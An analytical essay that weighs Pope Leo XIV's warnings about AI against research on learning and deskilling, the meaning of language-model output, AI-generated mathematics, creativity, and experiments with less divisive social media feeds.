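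The ALEKS records suggest that students also retain less when they study for less time. On supervised questions testing what college students had retained, the odds of solving a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students would otherwise have solved 60% of the word problems, they would now solve 53%, though the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%. In unsupervised tests, where students could use AI, the odds rose by 85%. It is hard to think of anything other than AI that would move the two results in opposite directions. But Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who had used AI, and they compared successive groups of students rather than following the same students over time.

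AI may also make people quicker to give up. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments on this with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on twelve fraction problems, and some participants had a chatbot that already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, compared with 74% and 11% for people who had never had it.

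That comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded anyone who got too few practice problems right, and the chatbot helped weaker participants pass. When they screened people beforehand in the second experiment, the gap narrowed to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Liu and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a third experiment, on reading comprehension. But participants in the fraction experiments earned the same whether or not they answered correctly, so some may have skipped problems out of annoyance at losing the chatbot. A session of about 15 minutes is also weak evidence of a lasting change in perseverance.

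### Uses that teach and uses that replace effort

AI seems to do the most harm when it takes over the part of a task that builds the skill. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants how they had used the chatbot, then compared how well they performed without it.

| How people used the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Problems solved without it | Problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
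| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| No chatbot available | n/a | 77% | 7% |

People who asked the chatbot for hints did about as well as those who had no chatbot. All the groups had scored similarly on an easy test at the start, but people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who ignored it did much better than those who never had one, most likely because they were more able or more motivated to begin with. Greater ability or motivation could also partly explain the results of those who asked for hints.

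Programmers show a similar pattern. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior developers complete a coding task with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them knew. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study, reports that developers with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterward, compared with 67% for those without. Those with AI finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that may have been due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors, perhaps because developers without AI made more errors and had to fix them on their own.

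| What developers used the AI for | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code, then answering questions about it | 2 | 86% |
| Writing code and explaining it | 3 | 68% |
| Explaining concepts only | 7 | 65% |
| Writing all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Writing more and more of the code | 4 | 35% |
| Finding and fixing errors | 4 | 24% |

These groups are tiny, and participants again chose how to use the AI. The developers who asked only about concepts scored about the same as those with no AI, so using it that way may have prevented harm without much benefit. The task also took less than an hour and used a chat assistant. The Decoder points out that AI agents, which need even less human involvement, could have a worse effect.

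Experiments that randomly assign people to different kinds of help are better evidence, and they don't support a simple rule against giving answers. In the Turkish trial, hints worked better than a chatbot that would solve the problem. But Walker and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues (2026) in which 199 American college students learned more when the AI immediately gave the correct answer with an explanation than when it began with encouragement and hints. In another study, high school students did better with a chatbot that showed its reasoning step by step than with one that gave only the solution. Giving students the answer may do little harm if they also have to follow the reasoning behind it.

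Prior knowledge of the subject also helps. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which using an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. A senior lawyer can probably see why the AI's draft is better or worse than their own, while a junior one may just accept it.

People don't always use AI in ways that help them learn. In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants asked the AI for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the AI was gone. Chatbots make asking very easy because they answer instantly and for free.

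### AI tutors and the wider evidence

Of 1,686 papers on AI in education, Walker and colleagues judged only 52 to be strong evidence of cause and effect. Of the 868 papers added in the latest update, 201 reported randomized trials or similar designs, but only 32 met their standard. They conclude that students are more likely to learn from AI when they use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but that neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026) reports in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* that almost all of the findings came with caveats.

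Strict standards matter here because looser reviews have been too favorable. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports on an audit of 39 papers that each pool the results of many studies of AI in education. All 39 were positive about AI, and the auditors found serious flaws in them.

AI tutors ought to be the best case for AI in education, since their developers build them to teach. Trials of tutors and other study chatbots in the Stanford review nevertheless had mixed results:

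- In Sierra Leone, teachers used Google's Gemini tutor in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. The trial covered 1,423 students, and those with the tutor gained 0.26 standard deviations over those without it. Stronger students gained more.
- In the United States, Taneja and colleagues (2026) had 124 biology students learn about a kind of cell division from a chatbot or by searching a textbook. Students whose chatbot used text and images scored higher than those whose chatbot used only text, but not measurably higher than those with the textbook. Students still found both chatbots easier and more engaging.
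- In Spain, Rotter and colleagues (2026) gave 105 university students reading tasks with or without a chatbot. Students did better on a later test when software decided when they could use the chatbot than when they could use it freely, but not measurably better than students who had no chatbot.

The Sierra Leone trial differed from the others in its teaching as well as its software. Teachers set the goals, students used the AI in pairs under supervision, and the class discussed the problems together. Some of the gain may have come from that way of teaching. A larger trial, with 6,997 American middle school students, suggests one reason a tutor may not help. The tutor's hints and explanations slowed students down, so they answered fewer questions, and overall they did no better on a later test.

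One small trial measured critical thinking itself and found a benefit. Kao and colleagues (2025), also in the Stanford review, gave some of 90 Taiwanese tenth-graders a version of ChatGPT that responds with questions and feedback. Those students scored higher on argument and critical thinking than students who gave each other feedback or had no extra help. The chatbot was set up to make students think, so the result doesn't contradict Leo.

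### Doctors who already had the skill

Studies of students can show that AI hinders learning, but researchers must study people who already have a skill to find out whether they lose it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that may become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before they began using AI routinely. After they had started using it, the figure for examinations without AI was 22.4%, according to Sánchez. A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could also have caused it.

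*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed before, during and after their use of AI software. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
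| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Afterward, neither group performed measurably better or worse than before, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. This is evidence against a rapid loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller or slower loss. The experienced doctors' true rate after AI could have been as low as about 23%, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

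Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) even found, in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, that doctors who had trained with detection software later did better on some measures of quality, though they studied only six doctors. None of this transfers easily to chatbots, because the software marks a spot that the doctor still has to look at and judge, whereas a chatbot can look, decide and write up the result.

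### Writing, calculators and search engines

People have long feared that tools would weaken the mind. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers writing to the Egyptian king Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that people will rely on writing instead of exercising their memory, and will seem to know a great deal while knowing very little. Teachers and parents later raised similar fears about calculators, and psychologists about search engines.

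One objection to Leo is that people adapted to earlier tools by giving up skills they no longer needed and putting the effort into something more useful. Writing may well have weakened the memory needed to recite long poems, but it also let people build up law and science over centuries. Calculators did less harm than many people feared. When Hembree and Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986, they found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally did at least as well with pencil and paper as students who didn't use them. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner found in *Google effects on memory* (2011) that people who expected to be able to look facts up later remembered them less well, but were better at remembering where to find them.

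The usual reply is that AI takes over judgement as well as storage. People still have to decide what to write in a notebook, work out which numbers to multiply on a calculator, and choose between search results and make sense of them. A chatbot can do all of that and write the conclusion. The person is left to check it, but checking also takes judgement, which people develop largely by doing the work themselves. The Decoder reports that Lee and colleagues call this an "irony of automation", in which AI takes over the routine tasks on which people would have practised.

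The reply is right about the difference between the tools, but handing over judgement is not new. People have long relied on lawyers and doctors to weigh evidence for them without losing the ability to reason. Socrates also complained that when you question a text, you only get the same words again. AI lacks this fault. A chatbot can explain a sentence in five different ways, so it can teach as well as replace thinking.

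Hembree and Dessart found one exception to their reassuring result about calculators. Sustained use seemed to hold back fourth graders, who are still learning basic arithmetic. The patent lawyers fit the same pattern, since the AI helped those who already knew the job. If the pattern holds more widely, Leo's warning applies most to children and beginners, although he addresses it to everyone.

King Thamus's other complaint, that people would think they knew more than they did, has held up better. The Turkish students are one example. Walker and colleagues describe another, in which 344 English pupils studied texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or both ways. The pupils thought the chatbot helped them more than note-taking, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least. But Contractor and Reyes found that students who had used AI estimated its effect on their scores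 fairly accurately.

### How long is the long run?

The longest randomized trial in the Stanford review lasted one school year and tested automated feedback on essays in Brazil before ChatGPT existed. The chatbot trials lasted a semester at most. Barcaui tested students after 45 days, and Contractor and Reyes tested them after a week, while the developers and the people solving fractions took their tests in the same session. None of these studies can show what ten years of daily use does to an adult, or whether people recover a weakened skill once they start practising again.

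Longer studies exist, but the researchers could not control who used AI. The ALEKS records cover almost three years after ChatGPT's release. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Programmers whose practice records looked more AI-assisted tended to improve more slowly, but this pattern did not appear among those who had qualified for the top contests, where AI is banned. Perhaps serious competitors use AI to support their practice rather than replace it, or perhaps talented people improve whatever tools they use. Gerlich's survey of 666 people, summarized in *PAUSE* (2026), found that heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. But people who dislike hard thinking may also be drawn to AI.

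The studies also test a narrow set of abilities. Someone could get worse at solving fractions or spotting growths in the bowel and still reason well about an election. Leo also mentions emotional and communication skills, which researchers have barely begun to study. In one two-week trial in the Stanford review, 134 university students discussed social dilemmas with AI companions or wrote about them in a journal. The students who used the companions became more confident in their social abilities, but nobody tested whether they got along better with other people.

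*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence will be hard to get, and does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. AI companies' records cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they can do without AI. A long randomized trial would also have to keep some people away from AI for years, which few would accept. A more realistic way to test Leo's claim would be to give the same adults a yearly reasoning test without AI and record how they use AI in between, including how often they ask for answers and how often for explanations.

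## Is AI-made work "unthought", and does it make people less creative?

Whether AI-made work is "unthought" depends on who was supposed to do the thinking. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model means anything by what it writes. In 2026 AI came up with mathematical ideas that no person had had, so "statistical compilations" poorly describes its best work. "Unthought thoughts" better describes ideas that people absorb without thinking about them, whoever produced them. Experiments suggest that AI makes people's stories and ideas a little more creative but also more alike.

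### The argument behind the phrase

Leo XIV does not explain why the products of AI would be "unthought thoughts", but his wording suggests an argument like this:

1. A thought needs someone who thinks it and means something by it.
2. AI output is a statistical compilation, with no one behind it who thinks or means anything.
3. So whatever looks like a thought in that output is one that nobody had.
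4. People who get their texts, music and videos mainly from AI therefore take in thoughts that nobody had.

Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that AI-made work harms anyone. A reader who works out what a sentence means and whether it is true is thinking the thought, even if nobody had thought it before. Only people who don't do this are harmed, which is presumably why Leo calls them "passive" consumers.

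The second step is the most disputed. Leo writes that AI simulates wisdom, knowledge and consciousness, and he assumes that a simulation is not the real thing. The best-known argument for that view comes from the American philosopher John Searle. Leo does not name him but uses his pair of terms, syntax and semantics. Leo worries that people will lose the ability to tell the two apart, whereas Searle argued that computers have only syntax.

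### The Chinese room

*The Chinese Room Argument*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts a thought experiment from 1980 in which Searle imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle looks up the shapes, follows the rules and passes out answers so good that the people outside think he speaks Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word of it. A computer running the same program does only what he does, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand Chinese either. He argued that minds grasp what symbols mean, while programs work only on their form, which is never enough to produce understanding.

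People who make the most common objection, called the systems reply, agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese but say that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, does. Searle answered that if he memorized the rules and did everything in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't know the Chinese word for hamburger. The philosopher Ned Block thinks the result would be more like two people in one head, only one of whom speaks Chinese. If someone asked the system in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, it wouldn't give Searle's answers.

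Other critics argued that a computer with cameras and arms could perhaps learn what a hamburger is, since people learn this by seeing and eating one. Searle replied that the cameras would only send more digits into the room. Others proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain neuron by neuron. Searle answered that one could run the same simulation with water pipes and valves, which obviously understand nothing.

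Several philosophers doubt that this is obvious. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. They also pointed out that no single neuron understands English, although the brain does.

The Chinese room is a good reason not to infer understanding from good answers alone. It is a weaker reason to deny that a program could ever understand, because showing that one part of a system lacks understanding does not show that the whole system lacks it. Searle is also an awkward source of support for Leo, because he thought that brains are machines and that understanding comes from their biology, whereas Leo writes in his message that humans are not "a species composed of predefined biochemical formulas".

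Searle was arguing about a program whose rules people had written by hand, while a language model learns its patterns from text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how critics have adapted his argument to these models. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined an octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two people and learns to imitate their messages without having seen the things they write about. In their view, a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, however large it gets. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish several ways words can connect to something beyond themselves, such as through the senses or through communication with others. A model might then have some of these connections and lack others. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the field "deeply divided" on whether models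 understand what they write.

### Does a sentence need someone who means it?

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) is the strictest defence of the idea that AI output is unthought. If a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, her intention determines whether she is talking about an animal or sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model has no such intentions, so when it produces the same sentence, nothing determines which kind of bat the sentence is about. They extend this argument to every word a model produces.

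They compare AI output to a trail in the sand that an ant happens to leave in the shape of a sentence. Someone who finds the trail will read a meaning into it, even if they know how it got there. People do the same with chatbots, and they can learn from it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers that bats can, they will take "bats" to mean the animals and learn something true. So even on this view, AI output can be useful to a reader who thinks about it.

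One objection is that words get much of their meaning from their relations to other words, and that a model captures those relations. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues, however, that these patterns are only "shadows of meaningful human language use", because human concepts also depend on what people sense and do.

Another objection is that a photocopy of a book means what the book means, even though the photocopier intends nothing. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) argue that even entirely new text can inherit meaning in this way. On this view, a language model is like a library. For example, a simple program that swapped names in existing sentences might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence would be false but meaningful, because its words and structure came from people who meant them.

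But Lederman and Mahowald think the library view doesn't easily explain how a model can make up a name for something new, since no earlier text used that name for it. The simplest explanation may be that the model intends the name to refer to the new thing, which would make the model more like a librarian. They count this as evidence that the model has beliefs and intentions, for anyone who accepts that a system has them if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well.

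The phrase "unthought thoughts" doesn't fit if a model is like a librarian, because then the model has thoughts of its own. It doesn't fit the comparison to a library either, because people had the thoughts, even though the model's output omits their names. Leo's other phrase, "anonymous products", describes the library case better, and it would strengthen his complaint that masterpieces have become training grounds for machines.

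### Not thought, or not thought through

"Unthought" can also mean that the consumer, rather than the producer, never thought the idea through. The Italian "pensieri non pensati" allows either reading, while the French translation in the Vatican's bulletin, "pensées non réfléchies", suggests thoughts that people have not reflected on.

On this reading, Leo's criticism holds even if machines can think. If the Chinese room understood Chinese perfectly, someone who copied out its answers without reading them would still not be thinking. But the criticism then applies to human work too. People repeat newspaper columnists' opinions without examining them, and film studios made formulaic sequels long before AI. AI makes it quicker and cheaper to get an answer without thinking about it.

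AI can also help people think. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Bianchi, Zou and Zhou, 2026) reports two studies of problem-solving games, with 139 and 111 people. Participants did better on their own later if the AI had explained the state of the game, and worse if it had just given them the next move. These are correlations, so more thoughtful players may have drawn more explanations from the AI. Some randomized experiments found that people did worse after losing access to the AI, but *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and modest gains for less educated participants.

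### Can a compilation contain a new idea?

Some of AI's results in 2026 go beyond compiling what others have already produced. On 6 October OpenAI released work on 372 open problems in mathematics, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many practical problems, such as finding the best way to divide a network, no fast algorithm can find even a slightly better approximation than the standard one.

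An AI proved a result that Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist, had been trying to prove for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. He published her reactions in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Proofs in this area rely on codes, ways of writing information so that a quick spot check can catch errors. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the familiar ones, and called it "alien craziness". She had expected a more natural code to work and thinks one still might.

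In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, in time proportional to the network's size. Earlier methods were either slightly slower or relied on random choices, and finding one that avoided both had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

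"Compilation" is the wrong word for this work if it means rearranging what people have already written. It could also mean building something new out of known parts, which mathematicians do too. Aaronson notes that two AI proofs of another famous conjecture, also released in November, end with a technique he calls "the oldest trick in the book".

These are AI's best results, though, and a chatbot's wedding speech may still be a compilation in Leo's sense. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 major problems and that the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs, and 14 others needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics.

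The discoveries also don't refute Searle. Many of the proofs come in a form that the program Lean can check by applying formal rules to symbols, so syntax alone is enough to establish that a proof is correct. In principle, the man in the Chinese room could hand out a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture without knowing what it was about.

If AI systems don't think, then Leo's phrase fits the new code in that proof, because nobody had thought of it when it appeared. But the code was part of one of the year's major results in mathematics, so being unthought by its producer can't be much of a defect in itself.

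Mathematicians mind if nobody thinks a proof through afterwards. The day after OpenAI's release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed a chatbot to piece together claims scattered across its pages. In November Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that mathematicians will be satisfied only when they can "reconstruct the ideas for themselves", which he expected to take years. Leo wants much the same, although his worry about unreliable answers hardly applies to a machine-checked proof.

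The spanning-tree paper also complicates Leo's complaint that AI's products have no author. An author normally comes up with the ideas and takes responsibility for them. AI supplied this paper's main ideas, but three people checked the work and put their names to it, so readers know who is responsible for any mistakes. In May, Leo XIV himself described technology as "a fruit of the genius of the human person", which suggests that AI's products come indirectly from people.

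### Better stories that are more alike

In the best-known experiment on AI and creativity, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) had 293 people write short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories written with AI ideas more creative, but those stories also resembled one another more.

*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) later found similar results. It pooled 28 studies, including Doshi and Hauser's, with 8,214 participants in total. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

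| Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|
| Creativity of AI alone, compared with people alone | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Creativity of people with AI, compared with people alone | +0.27 |
| Diversity of ideas from people with AI, compared with people alone | −0.86 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.27 means the average person using AI scores higher than about 61% of people working without it. The loss of diversity is much larger, but that estimate is based on only six comparisons.

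The same AI suggestion can improve individual stories while making them more alike. Suppose a hundred writers ask a chatbot for an idea for a story about the sea, and it offers thirty of them a lonely lighthouse keeper. Each of the thirty may write a better story than they would have alone, but an editor reading all hundred will keep finding the same character. Each writer has a good reason to take the suggestion, and none of them can see how many others have used it.

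Leo doesn't mention sameness, yet it may be the best-supported harm to creativity. It could be temporary. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) suggests that more capable models might write in more distinct styles, though the sameness could also compound. Most of the pooled studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that evidence on newer models arrives slowly because each one needs a new experiment with people.

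### What remains when the AI is gone

None of this shows whether AI makes people themselves less creative. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students through a seven-day experiment and tested them again 30 days after it ended. Some used ChatGPT for creative tasks and the rest worked alone. The ChatGPT users did better over five days of tasks, but their creativity was back at its starting level when they had to work without it on the seventh day and at the follow-up. Their ideas had also grown more alike, and this continued after they lost ChatGPT.

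The paper concludes that ChatGPT "boxes human creative capability in the long run", but data from 61 students over a month can't establish that. The students' return to their starting point means they gained nothing lasting but also lost nothing. The lingering sameness is more worrying. Perhaps the students had picked up ChatGPT's habits, but with a group this small, the study needs to be repeated before anyone relies on the result.

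People also feel less responsible for what they make with AI. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024) in which participants gave themselves 48% of the responsibility for ideas they had produced with ChatGPT, compared with 64% in the control group. They still claimed nearly half the responsibility, which is quite different from Leo's description of products without an author.

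### Who will pay for human work?

Leo's fear for the creative industry is partly about money, and the pooled results give it some support. If judges find AI's ideas about as creative as people's, a company that cares only about the product has a reason to stop paying people. AI work is already cheap in mathematics, where Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each of OpenAI's results cost $100 to $1,000 in computing.

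But average results are a poor guide to the best work. One of the studies in the pool found that the most creative people still beat the AI models of the time at thinking up unusual uses for everyday objects. That task is also very different from writing a novel. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) observes that in most experiments, people kept control of the work while AI made suggestions. Leo's fear is about work in which AI does nearly everything, and researchers have only begun to test what a person adds in that case.

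People who use AI aren't always passive consumers, either. According to *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, over half of ChatGPT messages are about writing or practical guidance, a category that includes help with creative ideas. Many of these users are trying to make something, even if they leave too much of it to the chatbot.

### The buried talent

Leo's image of buried talents comes from the parable in Matthew 25, in which one of three servants buries his money. The other two receive five talents and two talents, and double them by trading. A talent was worth many years of a labourer's wages. The master praises both in the same words, although one earned more than twice as much as the other.

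That equal praise suits Leo's point because it suggests that the master cares more about what the servants did with their gifts than about how much they produced. The Italian text makes this clearer, with "Rinunciare al processo creativo" (giving up the creative process) where the English has "renouncing creativity". Leo cares about how people grow by using their talents, and nobody grows by owning a poem that a machine wrote. A reader without his faith can accept much of this, since someone who plays the piano badly every evening gets something from it that a perfect recording can't give them.

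The parable supports Leo less well when the master tells the servant who buried his talent that he should at least have left it with the bankers to earn interest. The master would therefore have accepted someone else doing the work. Taken alone, the parable condemns leaving a gift idle, not delegating. Leo has to add that abilities, unlike money, grow only in the person who uses them, which is plausible but is not in Matthew.

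AI can also give people a reason to use their talents. Three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own after hearing rumours of the Unique Games proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026). Moshkovitz imagines a future for mathematics that is "heavenly if you have vision" and creative ideas, which AI would help check and carry out. She had spent about two years on the spanning-tree problem that AI has now solved. By Leo's standard those years were not wasted, because she spent them using her gift, though someone who values only the algorithm might disagree.

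## What does the message ask for, and would it work?

Leo demands action from companies, lawmakers, the media and schools, and is most specific about schools. Experiments suggest that platforms could build feeds that make people slightly less hostile to the other party, though some of these feeds gave users a worse experience. Regulators and American states have taken stronger action against feeds than Leo asked for, but mainly to protect children's health, and most of the cases are unfinished. Teaching people to judge information can work if it lasts for months. A short lesson about chatbots did not stop students from accepting wrong answers.

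### Who is supposed to do what

Leo XIV wants people to treat technology as an ally, and writes that such an alliance needs three pillars: responsibility, cooperation and education. These are the demands that bear on feeds or on reliance on AI:

| Who | What Leo asks of them |
|---|---|
| Heads of online platforms | To consider the common good and not only profit |
| AI developers | To be open about the design principles and moderation behind their systems, so that users can give informed consent |
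| Lawmakers and international regulators | To ensure respect for human dignity |
| Media companies | Not to let the pursuit of attention override their professional values |
| Schools | To teach media, information and AI literacy at every level |

A platform can meet the first demand too easily. Any company that gives some weight to something besides profit has met it, and Leo does not say how much weight would be enough. When he turns to lawmakers, he gives two examples of what regulation can do, preventing emotional attachment to chatbots and curbing misleading content. Oddly, he does not mention engagement-based ranking, which he earlier blamed for dividing people.

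Openness about design is of limited help. Even with X's published code, users can't tell why a particular post reached them. Informed consent also requires an alternative. If a platform offers only one version of its feed, someone who understands how it works and dislikes it can only leave.

The demand on the media would hurt any newsroom that met it alone. X's algorithm already put news at a disadvantage in 2023, so an editor who stops chasing reactions may lose even more readers to one who doesn't. Platforms that compete for attention have the same problem. Leo's second pillar, cooperation, is a sensible response. He writes that no sector can steer digital innovation alone, and wants technology companies, legislators, academics, artists, journalists and educators to take part. But he does not say who should go first, or what should happen to a company that refuses.

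### Feeds that favour common ground

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested whether platforms could be less divisive if they ranked posts differently. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit, the extension sent the posts the platform had selected to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the feed appeared. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, so it covered the US presidential election.

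Several of the designs used bridging-based ranking, which favours posts that people on opposing sides both value. Suppose 100 liberals and 100 conservatives see two posts about immigration. One mocks liberals and gets likes from 40 conservatives and 4 liberals. The other describes a town that settled a dispute over a shelter and gets 18 likes from each side. Ranking by total likes puts the mocking post first, by 44 to 36. A simple bridging rule might count only the likes from whichever side liked the post less, which would put the post about the town first, by 18 to 4.

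Stray and colleagues estimated this appeal in two ways. One design used a large language model to assess whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable, interesting and engaging. Others used software that scores posts for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, on the assumption that these qualities bring people together. The table gives the change in affective polarization for each design, in standard deviations.

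| Design | What it did | Change in polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging up | Moved posts with bridging qualities higher | Not significant |
| Bridging up, toxic down | Also moved insults, moral outrage and the like lower | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take unexpected positions | Not significant |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both sides would probably value | Not significant |
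| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics | −0.044 |

The five designs together lowered polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on the feeling thermometer, or about 3% of the average American gap in 2024. Only part of this change came from people warming toward the other party, because they also cooled toward their own. Stray and colleagues compare their result with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the earlier figure counted only feelings about the other party.

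Participants also became slightly more trusting of people in general. Their well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side and support for political violence did not measurably change.

These results are fragile. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and only 3,739 answered the last survey, though dropout rates were similar across groups. The researchers had also planned to test ten main outcomes. Even if none of the designs had any effect, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result. All five designs seemed to lower polarization, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but they shared a control group, so chance differences in that group could have skewed all five comparisons.

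The evidence for bridging itself is weaker than the overall result suggests. Diverse approval, the design closest to the strict definition of bridging, had no clear effect on polarization. Promoting posts with bridging qualities had a clear effect only when the researchers also demoted toxic posts, though the difference between the designs with and without demotion could be due to chance. Adding news, which involved no bridging, worked about as well.

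In principle, bridging could also demote accurate reporting that one side doesn't want to hear. A true report that a party's candidate took bribes will appeal mostly to the opposing party, and a ranking that requires approval from both sides would push it down along with the insults. Stray and colleagues want to make political conflict more constructive, not eliminate it. A platform that used bridging would need some way to protect accurate but unwelcome reporting.

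The researchers had also planned to promote nuance, but they dropped the software meant to detect it because it mostly picked out long comments. Leo complains that feeds penalize the effort to understand and reflect, but a company that wanted to reward this effort would first need a reliable way to recognize it.

### Turning down the loudest users

A second experiment focused on the small number of people who post a great deal. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a study led by William Brady on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 American users each saw one of three feeds. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed them in chronological order. The third gave less prominence to the heaviest posters and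 to posts likely to be toxic, and more to posts likely to lead to constructive dialogue.

The engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. This is useful support for Leo's claim about quick emotion because the best earlier evidence came only from Twitter. The researchers wrote the algorithm themselves, so they knew what it was designed to do, but it only imitated the ones large platforms use.

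The third feed showed people less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more. They also judged more accurately how much other people disapproved of toxic posts. Users of the engagement-based feed underestimated that disapproval and thought their network was more hostile to the other party. But their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly.

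Bluesky's users lean left, and two months is a short time. The chronological feed also showed people less contentious content than the engagement-based one, so a platform might get some of the benefit just by turning off its ranking. On Facebook in 2020, though, a chronological feed had mixed results.

Reducing the influence of extreme users also conflicts with Leo's warning in August about algorithms that decide who is seen. The third feed did this openly, and for a reason many people would accept. But some people who post constantly and angrily have a real grievance, and a company would have to be able to justify demoting them.

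### Would gains this small interest anyone?

Leo tells media companies not to chase "a few extra seconds of attention", and the amounts at stake are close to that. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the new designs reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but increased it by 19 on X. A company with hundreds of millions of users would notice such changes because it can sell fewer ads when people spend less time on its platform.

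The experiment therefore gives Facebook a reason not to change its feed. X seems to have missed an opportunity, since most of the designs increased the time people spent there and made them slightly less hostile. Stray and colleagues conclude that we can't assume every platform has already found the best trade-off between its own interests and society's. But the extension recorded only computer use, and an increase there may not carry over to phones, where most social media use takes place.

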